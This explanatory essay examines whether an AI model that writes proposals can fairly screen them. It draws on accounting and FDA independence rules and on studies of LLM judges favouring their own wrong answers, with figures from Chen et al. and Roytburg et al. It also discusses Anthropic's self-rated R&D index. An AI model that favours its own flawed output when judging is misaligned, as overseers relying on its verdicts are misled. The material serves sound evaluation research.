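# Self-review and independence when an AI system both generates and screens proposals

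## Generating, screening and deciding as separate tasks

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a list of options for a decision. They can also judge a list and cut it down. In self-review, one model screens the options it wrote. People have long worried about anyone marking their own work, but software raises a less familiar question about whether a second copy of the same model counts as a second reviewer.

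Suppose a city wants to reduce flood damage. An official asks a model for proposals and the model writes 40, such as raising the levee, buying out the houses on the lowest street, and replacing car parks with ground that absorbs water. Forty is too many for a ballot, so the official asks the same model to pick the best five. Residents vote on the five and the city carries out the winning proposal.

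This process has three roles. The generator is the model or person that produces the options. The screener scores, ranks or removes options before anyone decides. The decider is the person or body that makes the final choice among the options that remain. In the flood example, one model generates and screens the options, and the residents decide. The same roles exist when a laboratory chooses among research ideas or a federal agency drafts rules with AI.

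Most of the narrowing happens before the residents vote. The screener chooses one of the 658,008 possible sets of five proposals from the original 40, and the residents then choose one proposal from those five. If the screener removed the buyout and most residents would have backed it, the vote would still produce a winner, and the tally would not show that a more popular option had existed.

Political scientists call this kind of power agenda control. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, writes that political processes with voting invariably contain an element of it. He argues that predicting the result of a vote requires knowing the preferences of both the voters and whoever sets the agenda, the rules of the process, and what each side knows. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, quoted in FutureLearn's *The ‘second face’ of power*, wrote in 1962 that a person or group has power to the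 extent that it "consciously or unconsciously" raises barriers to the public airing of policy conflicts. They were writing about people, but if such barriers can be raised unconsciously, a screener needs no motive to have this power, and a slight, unnoticed habit of marking down unusual proposals would be enough.

The city could reduce the screener's control over the ballot by publishing all 40 proposals and letting residents put a rejected one back on. But somebody would then have to read all 40, which is the work the screening was meant to save.

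### How one model writes and judges

A language model continues text by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), selecting a token, adding it to the text and repeating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build these models in stages. In pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, which produces a "base model" with broad information about the world. In post-training, they refine it, partly with further examples and partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward can come from human preferences or, for tasks such as mathematics and code, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning, a "chain of thought", before they answer.

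When the official asks for flood proposals, the model continues the request with text of the kind that its training made probable. When the official asks which five are best, exactly the same thing happens. Researchers call a model in this second role an LLM judge: a language model that scores a text or chooses the better of two. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as

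E ← P(x ⊕ C)

where x is the item under review, C is the context (the instructions, and any earlier conversation), ⊕ joins the two into one input, P is the model's probability function, and E is the evaluation that comes out. A verdict of "7 out of 10" is therefore generated text, like the proposal it refers to. No separate measuring instrument sits behind it. It also follows that if the official asks for the verdict in the chat where the model wrote the proposals, that whole chat is part of C.

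The generator and the screener can be the same model under two different prompts, and the model can behave differently in each role. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) uses the words in this sense.

### Scores, pairs and rankings

In the simplest format, the judge sees one proposal at a time and gives it a score, commonly from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. Scoring takes little compute, but the scores are coarse. If a judge gives 40 proposals whole numbers from 1 to 5, at least eight of them must share a score, and the city still has to break the tie. Panickssery and colleagues got finer scores by weighting each possible rating by the probability that the model assigned to it. For example, a judge that assigns 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 5 gives a score of 4.4.

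In the second format, the judge sees two proposals and chooses the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that pairwise verdicts tend to agree better with human ones, since the judge can measure each text against the other. But they are also more easily swayed by superficial traits such as length and tone, and they can depend on which text comes first. In tests by Panickssery and colleagues, swapping the order of two news summaries reversed the choice of GPT-4 in 25% of cases, of GPT-3.5 in 58% and of Llama 2 in 89%. Those models are old, so these rates should not be applied to current ones, but running each comparison in both orders remains a common precaution. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) merge the two runs as follows. If the verdicts agree,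 that verdict stands. If one run gives a winner and the other a tie, the winner stands. If the runs give different winners, the result is a tie.

The third format is a ranking, usually built from many choices between two. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference* and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also list a "listwise" variant, in which the judge sees many texts in one prompt. The amount of work differs a great deal:

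| Method | Verdicts needed for 40 proposals |
|---|---|
| Score each proposal once | 40 |
| Compare every pair once | 780 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | 1,560 |
| Rank the whole list in one prompt | 1 |

The 780 comes from N(N−1)/2, the number of pairs among N items. A sorting procedure would need only around 200 comparisons, but it relies on consistent verdicts, and LLM judges can rank the levee above the buyout, the buyout above the absorbent ground, and the absorbent ground above the levee.

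Something then has to turn hundreds of wins and losses into one order. Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for this. It gives each proposal a strength s and assumes that proposal i beats proposal j with probability

s_i / (s_i + s_j)

If the levee has strength 3 and the buyout has strength 1, the levee should win three comparisons in four. The method starts with equal strengths and adjusts them to fit the record of wins as well as possible, counting a tie as half a win for each side. A cruder alternative is a tournament. In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025), which used no human ratings, GPT-4 chose between pairs of AI-written research proposals over ten rounds, and each proposal accumulated points across its matches.

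Ding and colleagues tried their method on real applications for time on three instruments at the Spallation Neutron Source, a research facility at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Scientists had written the proposals and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged them, so this was screening without self-review. The model's rankings correlated with the historical human rankings at roughly 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the round of applications, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. At the low end, the model and the human reviewers would have produced quite different shortlists.

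### Why the same model often does both

The obvious reason to let a model screen proposals is cost. Ding and colleagues estimate that one human review of a proposal costs $54.90, on the rough assumption that it takes an hour, and that one comparison by the model costs $0.0046. At those prices, a single human review of each of the 40 flood proposals would cost $2,196 and take a working week, while all 780 machine comparisons would cost $3.59.

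The lists are also growing beyond what people can read. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which tests whether models share the research taste of human scientists, used populations of 300 machine-written proposals each. At the Spallation Neutron Source, a proposal gets at most three expert reviews, and each expert handles up to nine proposals in a round. At those limits, reviewing 300 proposals would take 100 experts. Generating proposals now takes very little effort, but reading them still takes people a long time, so anyone who requests a long list will probably have a machine shorten it.

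Using the same model to generate and screen proposals is mostly a matter of convenience. Asking the model that wrote the list takes one more sentence in the same chat, while a second model means another supplier and another set of terms for handling data. Ding and colleagues used only providers that retain no data, which shows that the choice of supplier is not trivial for a public body. Some methods also include self-review by design. In self-refinement, for example, a model criticises its own draft and then rewrites it.

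Researchers who compare models often use a separate model as the judge. *Priced Guidance* (2026), which tests whether models can anticipate future research ideas, used GPT-5.5 because it had generated none of the candidates, and *IdeaTaste* chose a judge from outside the model families under test. Such choices are meant to avoid self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output.

### Ground truth and two kinds of error

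To identify a judge's mistake, one needs to know the right verdict from ground truth, a check of quality that does not depend on the judge. If the answer to a mathematics problem is 42, a solution that ends in 41 is wrong regardless of the judge's verdict. Similarly, a program that has to pass ten tests fails if it passes only nine.

Chen and colleagues built their experiments on checks of this sort. They used 500 mathematics problems with known numerical answers, multiple-choice questions about facts, and programming tasks that can be tested by running the code. To measure a judge's accuracy, they kept only the cases in which exactly one of the two answers was correct. If only the judge's own answer is right on 60 problems and only its rival's is right on 40, the calculation uses those 100 problems. It excludes the rest because, when both answers are right or both are wrong, a preference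 for one may be a matter of style.

Judged against a ground truth, a screener can err by keeping a bad option (a wrong acceptance) or removing a good one (a wrong rejection). Suppose that eight of the 40 flood proposals would work, and that the shortlist of five contains three that work and two that do not. The screener has made two wrong acceptances and five wrong rejections. Three of those rejections were unavoidable because the shortlist has room for only five of the eight good proposals, but the other two were misjudgements.

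Counting correct verdicts hides most of this. The screener was right about 33 of 40 proposals (82.5%), only slightly better than the 80% it would have scored by rejecting all of them. The two errors also have different consequences, because residents can still vote down a bad proposal that reaches the ballot but cannot vote for a good one that was screened out.

A common measure of how well a judge separates good items from bad is AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of good items accepted against the share of bad items accepted, for every possible pass mark. The area under it is the probability that a randomly drawn good item scores above a randomly drawn bad one. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* gives the equivalent definition for medical tests, the probability that a randomly drawn patient with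 the disease has a higher test value than a randomly drawn healthy person. Suppose two good proposals score 8 and 5, and three bad ones score 6, 3 and 2. The good proposal scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one good and one bad proposal, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC depends only on how the judge ranks the proposals, not on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 7, the judge above accepts only the proposal that scored 8. If it became more lenient and scored every proposal one point higher, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but a bad proposal would now pass with a 7.

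A judge with a high AUROC can also produce a poor shortlist. In the earlier example of 40 proposals, eight of them good, suppose the judge ranks two bad ones first and puts everything else in the right order. It then correctly orders 240 of the 256 pairs of one good and one bad proposal, for an AUROC of 0.94, but two of its top five proposals would not work.

### When no answer key exists

Policy proposals seldom have a ground truth. The city might learn years later whether the proposal it carried out works, but only if the right kind of storm arrives, and it can never learn whether the other 39 would have worked.

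Ding and colleagues had this problem with their neutron experiments. Lacking a true ranking, they checked the rankings against later publications, but only for accepted proposals, because the rejected experiments were never run. Their measure is near 1 when publications cluster among the top-ranked proposals. For one instrument, the model's ranking scored 0.481 and the human ranking 0.474; for another, the scores were 0.542 and 0.514. These figures support their conclusion that the model did no worse than people. But if ranks are spread evenly, a ranking unrelated to publications would score about 0.5, so neither ranking seems to have predicted much. A screen that matches human reviewers may therefore still be little help to a city in predicting which proposals would work.

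Studies of research ideas face the same gap and use proxies to fill it. *Priced Guidance* tests whether a generated idea matches a summary of a target paper. *IdeaTaste* compares proposals with what researchers published in 2026, and also has human reviewers score proposals and papers without knowing which is which. The blind review is necessary because a proposal that matches no paper could be weak or could be a sound direction that nobody has taken yet. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two current models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, compared research proposals on novelty, significance, feasibility, clarity and expected effectiveness. Two researchers also ranked proposals on ten topics to check whether people agreed with the models. Such agreement would be some evidence that the models judged well, but it cannot show that the two researchers were right.

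Experiments on models judging their own output have the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier experiments typically used open-ended tasks such as dialogue or summarising, where it is hard to tell bias from a real difference in quality. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, had models compare their own news summaries with summaries by other models and by people. Chen and colleagues instead used mathematics, factual questions and code because the answers can be checked. However, these tasks are less like judging proposals for the flood ballot. Developers can train models directly on mathematics and code, since an automatic check can supply the reward, but they have no such check for a levee or a buyout. A judge may well be more reliable on the tasks researchers can score than on those a city would give it.

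## What makes a reviewer independent

When there is no answer key to check a verdict against, people who rely on it usually ask who gave it and whether that person could judge fairly. Auditors, engineers and legislatures faced this problem long before software existed, and they have used "independent" to mean several different things.

### Professions that restrict self-review

The code of ethics of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) defines a "self-review threat" as the danger that an accountant will not properly evaluate an earlier judgment or piece of work that the current task relies on. The earlier work can be the accountant's own or that of someone else in the same firm. In one of IESBA's examples, an accountant writes the feasibility study behind a company's decision to buy another business, then decides how the purchase should appear in the accounts.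 If the accounts showed that the purchase was a bad one, they would also show that the accountant's study was flawed.

IESBA lists four other threats beside it:

| Threat | What distorts the judgment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest | The accountant has a loan from the employer |
| Advocacy | Promoting a client's or employer's position too far | The accountant can slant a prospectus to win better financing |
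| Familiarity | A long or close relationship | A close relative makes decisions that affect the accounts |
| Intimidation | Actual or perceived pressure | The accountant risks dismissal over an accounting disagreement |

Self-review and self-interest are easy to confuse. In self-review, an accountant with nothing to gain can still miss a mistake in their own work because the assumption behind it still seems reasonable to them. *Objectivity of Engagement Quality Reviewer and Other Appropriate Reviewers*, a pronouncement for accountants, lists the discovery of a significant error in the firm's own earlier work under self-interest. In that case, the accountant has already seen the mistake and may keep quiet about it.

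IESBA does not ban self-review outright. An accountant who identifies a threat must ask whether a reasonable and informed outsider would still conclude that the accountant was complying with the code. If not, the accountant must remove the cause, apply a safeguard or give up the work. For audits, IESBA also requires both "independence of mind", which means freedom from compromising influences, and "independence in appearance", which means avoiding circumstances that would lead such an outsider to doubt the auditor. Appearance matters because investors cannot inspect an auditor's state of mind, and residents have the same problem with the model that shortened their ballot.

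Businesses use a related control called separation of duties. If the clerk who approves an invoice cannot also send the money, a thief needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. The control works against dishonesty, but it does much less against a shared mistake, because two honest clerks who use the same outdated price list will both miss the same overpayment.

In *Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), the English political theorist James Harrington based a similar rule for governments on how two girls share a cake. One cuts and the other chooses, so the girl who cuts will do it evenly because she gets whatever the other leaves. Harrington gave the cutting to a senate, which debates and proposes laws, and the choosing to an assembly that represents the whole people. He expected the senators to be wiser than everyone else but still denied them the choice, because "the interest of the few is not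 the profit of mankind".

The flood ballot resembles Harrington's rule in that the model proposes and the residents choose, but the residents see only five of 40 proposals, while the girl who chooses can see the whole cake. Harrington's senate weighs the arguments before it proposes anything, so his rule separates the decider from the generator but leaves the screening with the generator. A model also lacks the cake-cutter's incentive to divide evenly, because it gets no slice.

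Design review of medical devices is closer to screening. For years the US Food and Drug Administration required every review to include at least one person who was not directly responsible for the design stage under review. FDA (1997) explained to manufacturers that "those who are too close to the design may overlook design errors". The agency did not assume a bad motive, and it accepted reviewers from the same company if they had not been significantly involved in the work. It described the aim as "a fresh perspective".

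The guidance includes an example in which a fresh perspective was not enough. A small manufacturer showed a new device to several surgeons on its advisory board, who all thought it was terrific. Two experienced operating-room nurses then joined the final review and disliked some of the device's features. Nurses were its main users, but the manufacturer had not consulted any before then. After more market research, it changed the design. The surgeons had missed the problems because they were not the main users, rather than out of loyalty to the designers.

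The FDA has since dropped the explicit requirement for an independent reviewer. Its *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) adopted an international standard, ISO 13485, which calls for representatives of the functions concerned and "other specialist personnel". When commenters pointed out the omission, the agency acknowledged the change and replied that independent review makes an important contribution, but that manufacturers need the flexibility to choose their own reviewers. The new rule took effect on February 2, 2026, according to *Harmony and Me*, a summary by the law firm AGG.

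### Independence of interest, information and error

These rules protect against different failures, so it helps to separate three properties that a reviewer can have.

- Independence of interest: the reviewer has no stake in whether the option passes.
- Independence of information: the reviewer does not know who produced the option or how the author reasoned.
- Independence of error: the reviewer does not tend to make mistakes on the same items as the author.

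The last of these has a simple mathematical form. If the author is wrong on a share a of the items, and the reviewer working alone would be wrong on a share b, then independent errors coincide on a share

a × b

If the generator and the reviewer are each wrong on 20% of items and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4% of items. If their errors coincide completely, both will be wrong on 20%, and the reviewer catches none of the generator's errors.

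A reviewer can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose an engineer proposes raising the levee by a metre, and his calculation uses an old rainfall table that understates recent storms. A retired colleague who reviews the plan gains nothing either way, but he has explained his reasoning to her and she trusts the same table, so she has only independence of interest. A building contractor reviews an anonymous copy with the reasoning removed. He has only independence of information, because he hopes to win the construction work and uses the same table.

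The third reviewer is a homeowner who would lose part of her garden to the higher levee. She knows the engineer, has heard him present the plan and wants it to fail. But she has recorded the water level in her street for 20 years, and her records do not match his table. She has only independence of error, but she is the one reviewer of the three likely to discover that a metre is not enough. An opponent with an obvious stake can therefore be a useful reviewer, although the city should also check her figures.

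In the formula for an LLM judge, E ← P(x ⊕ C), removing the author's name changes the option x, and starting a new conversation changes the context C. Both changes can give the judge independence of information, but they leave the model's probability function P the same. If training left the model with a false belief about the price of pumps, that belief is in P both when the model drafts the proposal and when it judges it.

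### The case against self-review

The argument for keeping the generator away from the screen can be set out in four steps:

1. A screen exists to catch the generator's faults.
2. A generator is lenient towards its own work or blind to its own faults.
3. An approval says little about an option if a faulty option would have received it too.
4. So the generator's approval of its own option adds little.

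How much passing a screen raises a proposal's chance of working depends on how many bad options get through. Suppose again that eight of the 40 flood proposals would work, so a proposal drawn at random has a 20% chance of working. If a screen passes all eight good proposals and 24 of the 32 bad ones, a proposal that passes has a 25% chance. If it passes all eight good proposals and only eight bad ones, the chance rises to 50%.

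The phrase "lenient or blind" covers two defects with different consequences. A judge that is equally lenient toward all its own proposals can let bad ones reach a pass mark. This leniency does not change the top five if the judge wrote the whole list, but it can if residents added proposals.

A reviewer's blindness to errors it shares with the generator harms the ranking even when every proposal has the same author. A plan that relies on cheap pumps will rank high if the reviewer also wrongly believes that pumps are cheap. But a model selects its tokens partly by chance, so some of its mistakes are slips, and a second reading may catch a wrong total in a column of costs. Checking a sum can also be easier than producing a whole budget. The argument for an independent reviewer is therefore stronger for mistaken assumptions than for slips.

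The risk of self-review also depends on what the screen is for. The risk is lower when the official only wants to remove duplicates or proposals that exceed a stated budget, because a person can quickly check a sample of the rejections.

IESBA lists self-review separately from self-interest, and the FDA's reason for a fresh perspective had nothing to do with money. The common objection that a model has no career to protect and no fee to earn is therefore a good answer only to the self-interest threat. It also leaves out the company behind the model. Suppose one of the 40 proposals is a flood-warning service that runs on the developer's software. If the proposal passes, the developer earns money even though the model does not, and the developer controls how the model is trained.

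An official can have a model review a proposal with no memory of writing it by opening a new chat. This is an advantage over a human auditor, who cannot forget last year's audit. The new chat removes the earlier conversation as a source of bias, though experiments would have to show how much that changes the verdict. It cannot remove a false belief that the model acquired in training, so the model may repeat the mistake it made when writing the proposal.

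The hardest objection to answer is that the model that wrote the proposals may also be the best judge available. The FDA's guidance called for reviewers with technical competence "at least comparable to the developers", and suggested that a small company might have to hire a consultant to get both competence and independence. When the most capable model generates the proposals, there may be no such consultant. Suppose 20 of the proposals have serious faults, and the strong model finds ten of them in its own work while a weaker model from another company finds eight. If the city can use only one reviewer, self-review is the better choice.

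The answer changes if the city can use both models. Suppose five of the eight faults the weaker model finds are among the ten the strong model misses. Together they find 15 faults. The weaker model is then worth having because it makes different mistakes, even though it makes more of them. However, a second reviewer with a veto will also reject some good proposals that the first would have passed.

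A city should therefore not count the generator's approval as a second opinion until it has some evidence that the model can catch the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Self-review may still be useful, and an outside reviewer would not necessarily do better.

### Five hard cases

The three definitions give mixed verdicts on the arrangements that people actually use:

| Reviewer | Interest | Information | Error |
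|---|---|---|---|
| The same model in a fresh context | Depends on the subject | Mostly | Very little |
| Another model from the same developer | Depends on the subject | Yes, if blind | Partial |
| Another developer's model with the same rubric | Usually | Yes, if blind | Partial, but not for faults in the rubric |
| The person who wrote the prompt | Seldom | No | Partial |
| Claude models rating Claude's share of research | No, because of the developer | No | Doubtful |

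A model that reviews its own proposal in a fresh context has no memory of writing it, and so no earlier conclusion to defend. But its training is the same, so it would probably reach the same conclusion again. It may also recognise the proposal as its own from the style.

Professional rules suggest different answers about whether a model can independently review the work of another model from the same developer. IESBA's definition of self-review includes work by anyone else in the same firm, so by analogy the second model would not count as independent. The FDA, however, accepted reviewers from the same company. The difference makes sense because an auditor has to reassure outsiders, while a design review mostly has to find faults. For finding faults, who developed the models matters less than what the models have in common. Two models trained on much the same data, such as the public internet,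 may share a mistake about pumps even if they come from rival companies. Determining how far their errors overlap requires measurement.

Using two developers' models does not help much if both follow the same faulty rubric, the written list of criteria for scoring. Suppose the city's rubric gives points for low construction cost and none for maintenance. Both models may then prefer a cheap levee that needs expensive repairs every spring, and their agreement would be weak evidence that the levee is a good choice, because they share a rubric. To find what a rubric leaves out, a city needs a reviewer who starts from a different question, such as what the proposal will cost to run. If the generator wrote the rubric, it is in effect still doing part of the screening, whichever model fills in the scores.

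The official who wrote the prompt helped shape the proposals by choosing what to ask for, even though she did not write them. If she requested "engineering measures", the model may never have suggested buying out the lowest street, and she is unlikely to notice the omission when she reads a list that matches her request. She may well still spot a levee drawn through a school playground, because she has local knowledge that the model lacks. Under the old FDA rule, she could have taken part in a review but could hardly have served as the person without direct responsibility. Even someone quite separate from a model can defer to it, and IESBA also warns accountants about automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output even when contradictory information raises doubts about it.

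The last case is an AI company's measurement of its own work. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 ("leads"), the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic put 26% of the work at that level in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5. It built the measurement from internal records, including Slack messages, and notes that it used its own models to make the ratings.

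Nothing was being selected here, but the models were still assessing work that Claude had taken part in. Claude receives no bonus for a high score. Anthropic does have a stake, but it is hard to say which result the company would prefer, since a high figure both advertises its product and supports its warnings about the speed of AI development. The authorship cannot be hidden, because the question is how much of the work Claude did. A model that misjudges how much help it needed on a task may also make the same mistake when it reads the records of that task.

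The scale came from outside the company, so Anthropic did not invent its own definition of "leads". The rise since February may also be more reliable than the 26% itself. If the rater overstated Claude's role by the same amount in both months, the error would not affect the difference between them. That holds only if the same model rated both months with the same instructions, and if its bias did not grow as Claude's work became harder to follow.

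An outside reviewer can question the assumptions as well as the ratings. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined an earlier Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR argued that the report's overall reasoning missed the possibility of AI speeding up AI research substantially before automating it fully. Self-review is least likely to catch this kind of fault, because an author who has overlooked a possibility has no obvious reason to look for it on a second reading.

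Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its employees, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. They could then read the records behind a figure such as the 26%, which outsiders normally cannot. But working beside the staff for months can also make evaluators too sympathetic to the people under review, a danger known as the familiarity threat. They could partly guard against this by rating a sample of the records before seeing the ratings from Anthropic's models.

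## Telling bias from a correct preference for one's own answer

How often a model chooses its own answers doesn't show whether it is biased unless someone has checked which answers were better. Suppose a model judges its own answers against a rival's on 100 mathematics problems and votes for its own 70 times. If its answer was better on 70 of the problems, a flawless judge would also have voted for it 70 times. If its answer was better on only 40, at least 30 of the votes were undeserved.

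### The arithmetic of self-preference

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, set out the calculation as follows. The judge sees a question with two answers, its own and a rival's, and the researchers read off the probability that it votes for its own. The average of this probability over all the questions is the self-preference score, SP. Accuracy, Acc, is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better according to the ground truth. (Acc therefore measures how good the model is as a generator, not as a judge.) The bias is the difference:

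Bias = SP − Acc

This can be split further, because a vote for oneself is a mistake on some questions and correct on others. The split uses two more averages:

- ILSP, for "illegitimate self-preference", is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse.
- LSP, for "legitimate self-preference", is the average probability that it votes for its own answer when that answer is better.

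The self-preference score combines the two, so SP = Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP. Subtracting Acc from both sides gives

Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The first term covers cases where the judge prefers its own answer even though that answer doesn't deserve it, and the second covers cases where its own answer deserves to be preferred but the judge doesn't prefer it.

Take a judge with Acc = 0.6, ILSP = 0.4 and LSP = 0.9. On 100 questions its answer is better on 60, and it votes for itself on 54 of those. Its answer is worse on the other 40, and it votes for itself on 16 of them. That makes 70 votes for itself when it deserved 60:

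Bias = 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10

The ten surplus votes are a net figure, so the two kinds of mistake can cancel out. If LSP were 0.73 instead of 0.9, the bias would be almost zero, but the judge would still vote for 40% of its own worse answers. Researchers studying harmful self-preference therefore look mainly at ILSP.

A judge with no preferences can also show a positive bias. If it flips a coin on every question, ILSP and LSP are both 0.5, and the bias is 0.5 − Acc. A weak generator that judges this way, and whose answer is better on only 30% of questions, would show a bias of 0.20 in its own favour. Its ILSP of 0.5 would also look worse than the 0.4 in the example above.

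### Tests with known answers

The news-summary comparisons that Panickssery and colleagues ran in early 2024 had no ground truth for calculating Acc. Some later researchers used a panel of other models as a substitute, and others used tasks with checkable answers.

Chen and colleagues took the second route, with the mathematics, factual and programming tasks described earlier. Their judges were 11 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, and a rough measure of its size). Every judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from the very small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Earlier experiments had often compared each judge with different models, so a judge could seem biased toward its own answers just because the other models were weak. All 11 judges date from 2024, and the percentages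 below may not hold for current models.

Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations across the 11 models of 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for factual questions and 0.90 for code. But part of this correlation comes from the study's design, because one of the two answers was always the judge's own. A model that always voted for itself would be right whenever its own answer was right, so a strong generator could score well as a judge without reading the other model's answer.

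When the best models preferred their own answers, they were mostly right. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models solved correctly, Qwen2.5-72B's votes for its own answer were correct 97% of the time, averaged over the seven rivals. On factual questions the average was 84%, but against GPT-4o alone it was 45%, since GPT-4o more often had the right answer. The same tendency to prefer one's own answer therefore does much more harm when the rival is strong.

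Judges showed harmful self-preference on problems they had answered wrongly themselves. Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time on mathematics problems that it got wrong and its rival got right. The much smaller Llama-3.2-3B did so 33% of the time. Across the 11 models, this rate tended to rise with ability, clearly for mathematics and factual questions but only weakly for code.

The stronger model may still make fewer harmful choices in total if its answer is less often the worse one. For example, if its answer were worse on 5 problems in 100, a rate of 86% would produce about four bad verdicts, while the small model's rate of 33% would produce 13 if its answer were worse on 40. The 86% is also less reliable than it looks because it averages seven rivals equally. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 100% of cases against five of them, but in only 53% against GPT-4o and 50%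 against Mistral-Small. A weak rival seldom solves a problem that the strongest judge has missed, so some of the 100% figures are probably based on only a few problems.

Chen and colleagues then let some of the judges reason before they voted. In one setting the same model wrote out a short chain of thought. In another, a version of the model trained to produce long reasoning took its place. The rate of harmful self-preference on mathematics fell in every case:

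| Judge | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long-reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 22.8% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3% | 21.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5% | 27.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |

Comparing the first two columns is fairer because both use the same model. The long-reasoning versions had further training, which may have changed more than the length of their reasoning.

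### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

A rate such as 86% could reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than bias. To measure harmful self-preference, researchers look only at questions the judge got wrong, which selects for questions it finds hard. A judge that cannot solve a problem will also struggle to compare two solutions to it, and may pick the wrong one regardless of who wrote it.

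Roytburg and colleagues test this explanation with a control:

1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer is wrong and the rival's is right.
2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the rival's.
3. Replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a third model, called the proxy, and leave the question and the rival's answer as they were.
4. Record the probability that the judge votes for the proxy's answer.
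5. Subtract the second probability from the first.

In symbols, with x for the question and o_J, o_R and o_K for the answers of the judge, the rival and the proxy, the result for one question is

Δs(x) = s(x, o_J, o_R) − s(x, o_K, o_R)

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the first of the two answers. When several other models also failed the question, the researchers average over all of them. They count as self-preference only the average surplus, which is how much more the judge likes its own wrong answer than somebody else's.

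The judge in the worked example votes for its own worse answers with probability 0.40. If it votes for the proxies' worse answers with probability 0.33, the surplus is 0.07. About 13 of the 16 undeserved votes per 100 questions would then have gone to a wrong answer by any author, and only about three depend on the judge having written the answer.

### How much of the earlier evidence survives

Roytburg and colleagues re-ran four earlier experiments in this way, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues, using 37,448 pairs of answers in total. The surplus is statistically significant in 28 (52%) of the 54 combinations of judge and task in their main results table. It is zero or negative in 21 (39%), though the paper's introduction gives that share as 44%.

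The paper describes its headline figure, 89.6%, in two contradictory ways. According to the abstract, the results that remain significant cover 89.6% of total self-preference, which would mean that nearly all of the effect survived. According to the introduction, the judges' uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of it on average, which would mean that nearly all of it disappeared. The results table supports the introduction. Averaging the control's percentage reduction in each judge's rate over the 50 combinations that do not involve news summaries gives 89.6%. Including the summaries raises the average to 93.5%.

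Even this figure is an average of percentages, some of which are above 100% because the surplus was negative in those cases. More simply, over the same 50 combinations, judges voted for their own worse answer with an average probability of about 39%, and about 5 percentage points of that were surplus.

The average hides large differences between judges:

| Judge and task | Votes for own worse answer | Surplus over proxy, in points |
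|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, following instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, following instructions | 22.3% | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, mathematics | 28.3% | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

On the instruction-following task, Qwen2.5-0.5B had the highest raw rate of harmful self-preference of the eight judges and Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest. The control nearly reverses that order. The small model's judgments were close to random, while the larger model was usually right but did favour its own answers. Someone who had picked Qwen2.5-32B for its low raw rate would have gained nothing by switching to a judge that could not tell good answers from bad.

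So the pattern that Chen and colleagues found in stronger models has not vanished. Qwen2.5-72B kept a significant surplus on mathematics, factual questions and code. (Its rate on mathematics is 54% here and 86% in the experiment by Chen and colleagues because they counted final verdicts, while Roytburg and colleagues averaged probabilities.)

The benefit of reasoning is less clear after the control. When judges reasoned before voting, the surplus was smaller in 11 of 15 combinations, but on mathematics it grew for three of the five judges. For Qwen2.5-14B, it rose from about −3 points to 18. The two runs used different numbers of examples, so small changes mean little. Still, a city should not assume that a reasoning model is free of self-preference.

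The control depends on the proxy's answer being about as bad as the judge's, but one wrong answer can be far more convincing than another. When Roytburg and colleagues used only proxies that had reached the same wrong final answer, or only the two models closest to the judge in ability, the strongest judges still showed a positive surplus, though several results near zero changed sign.

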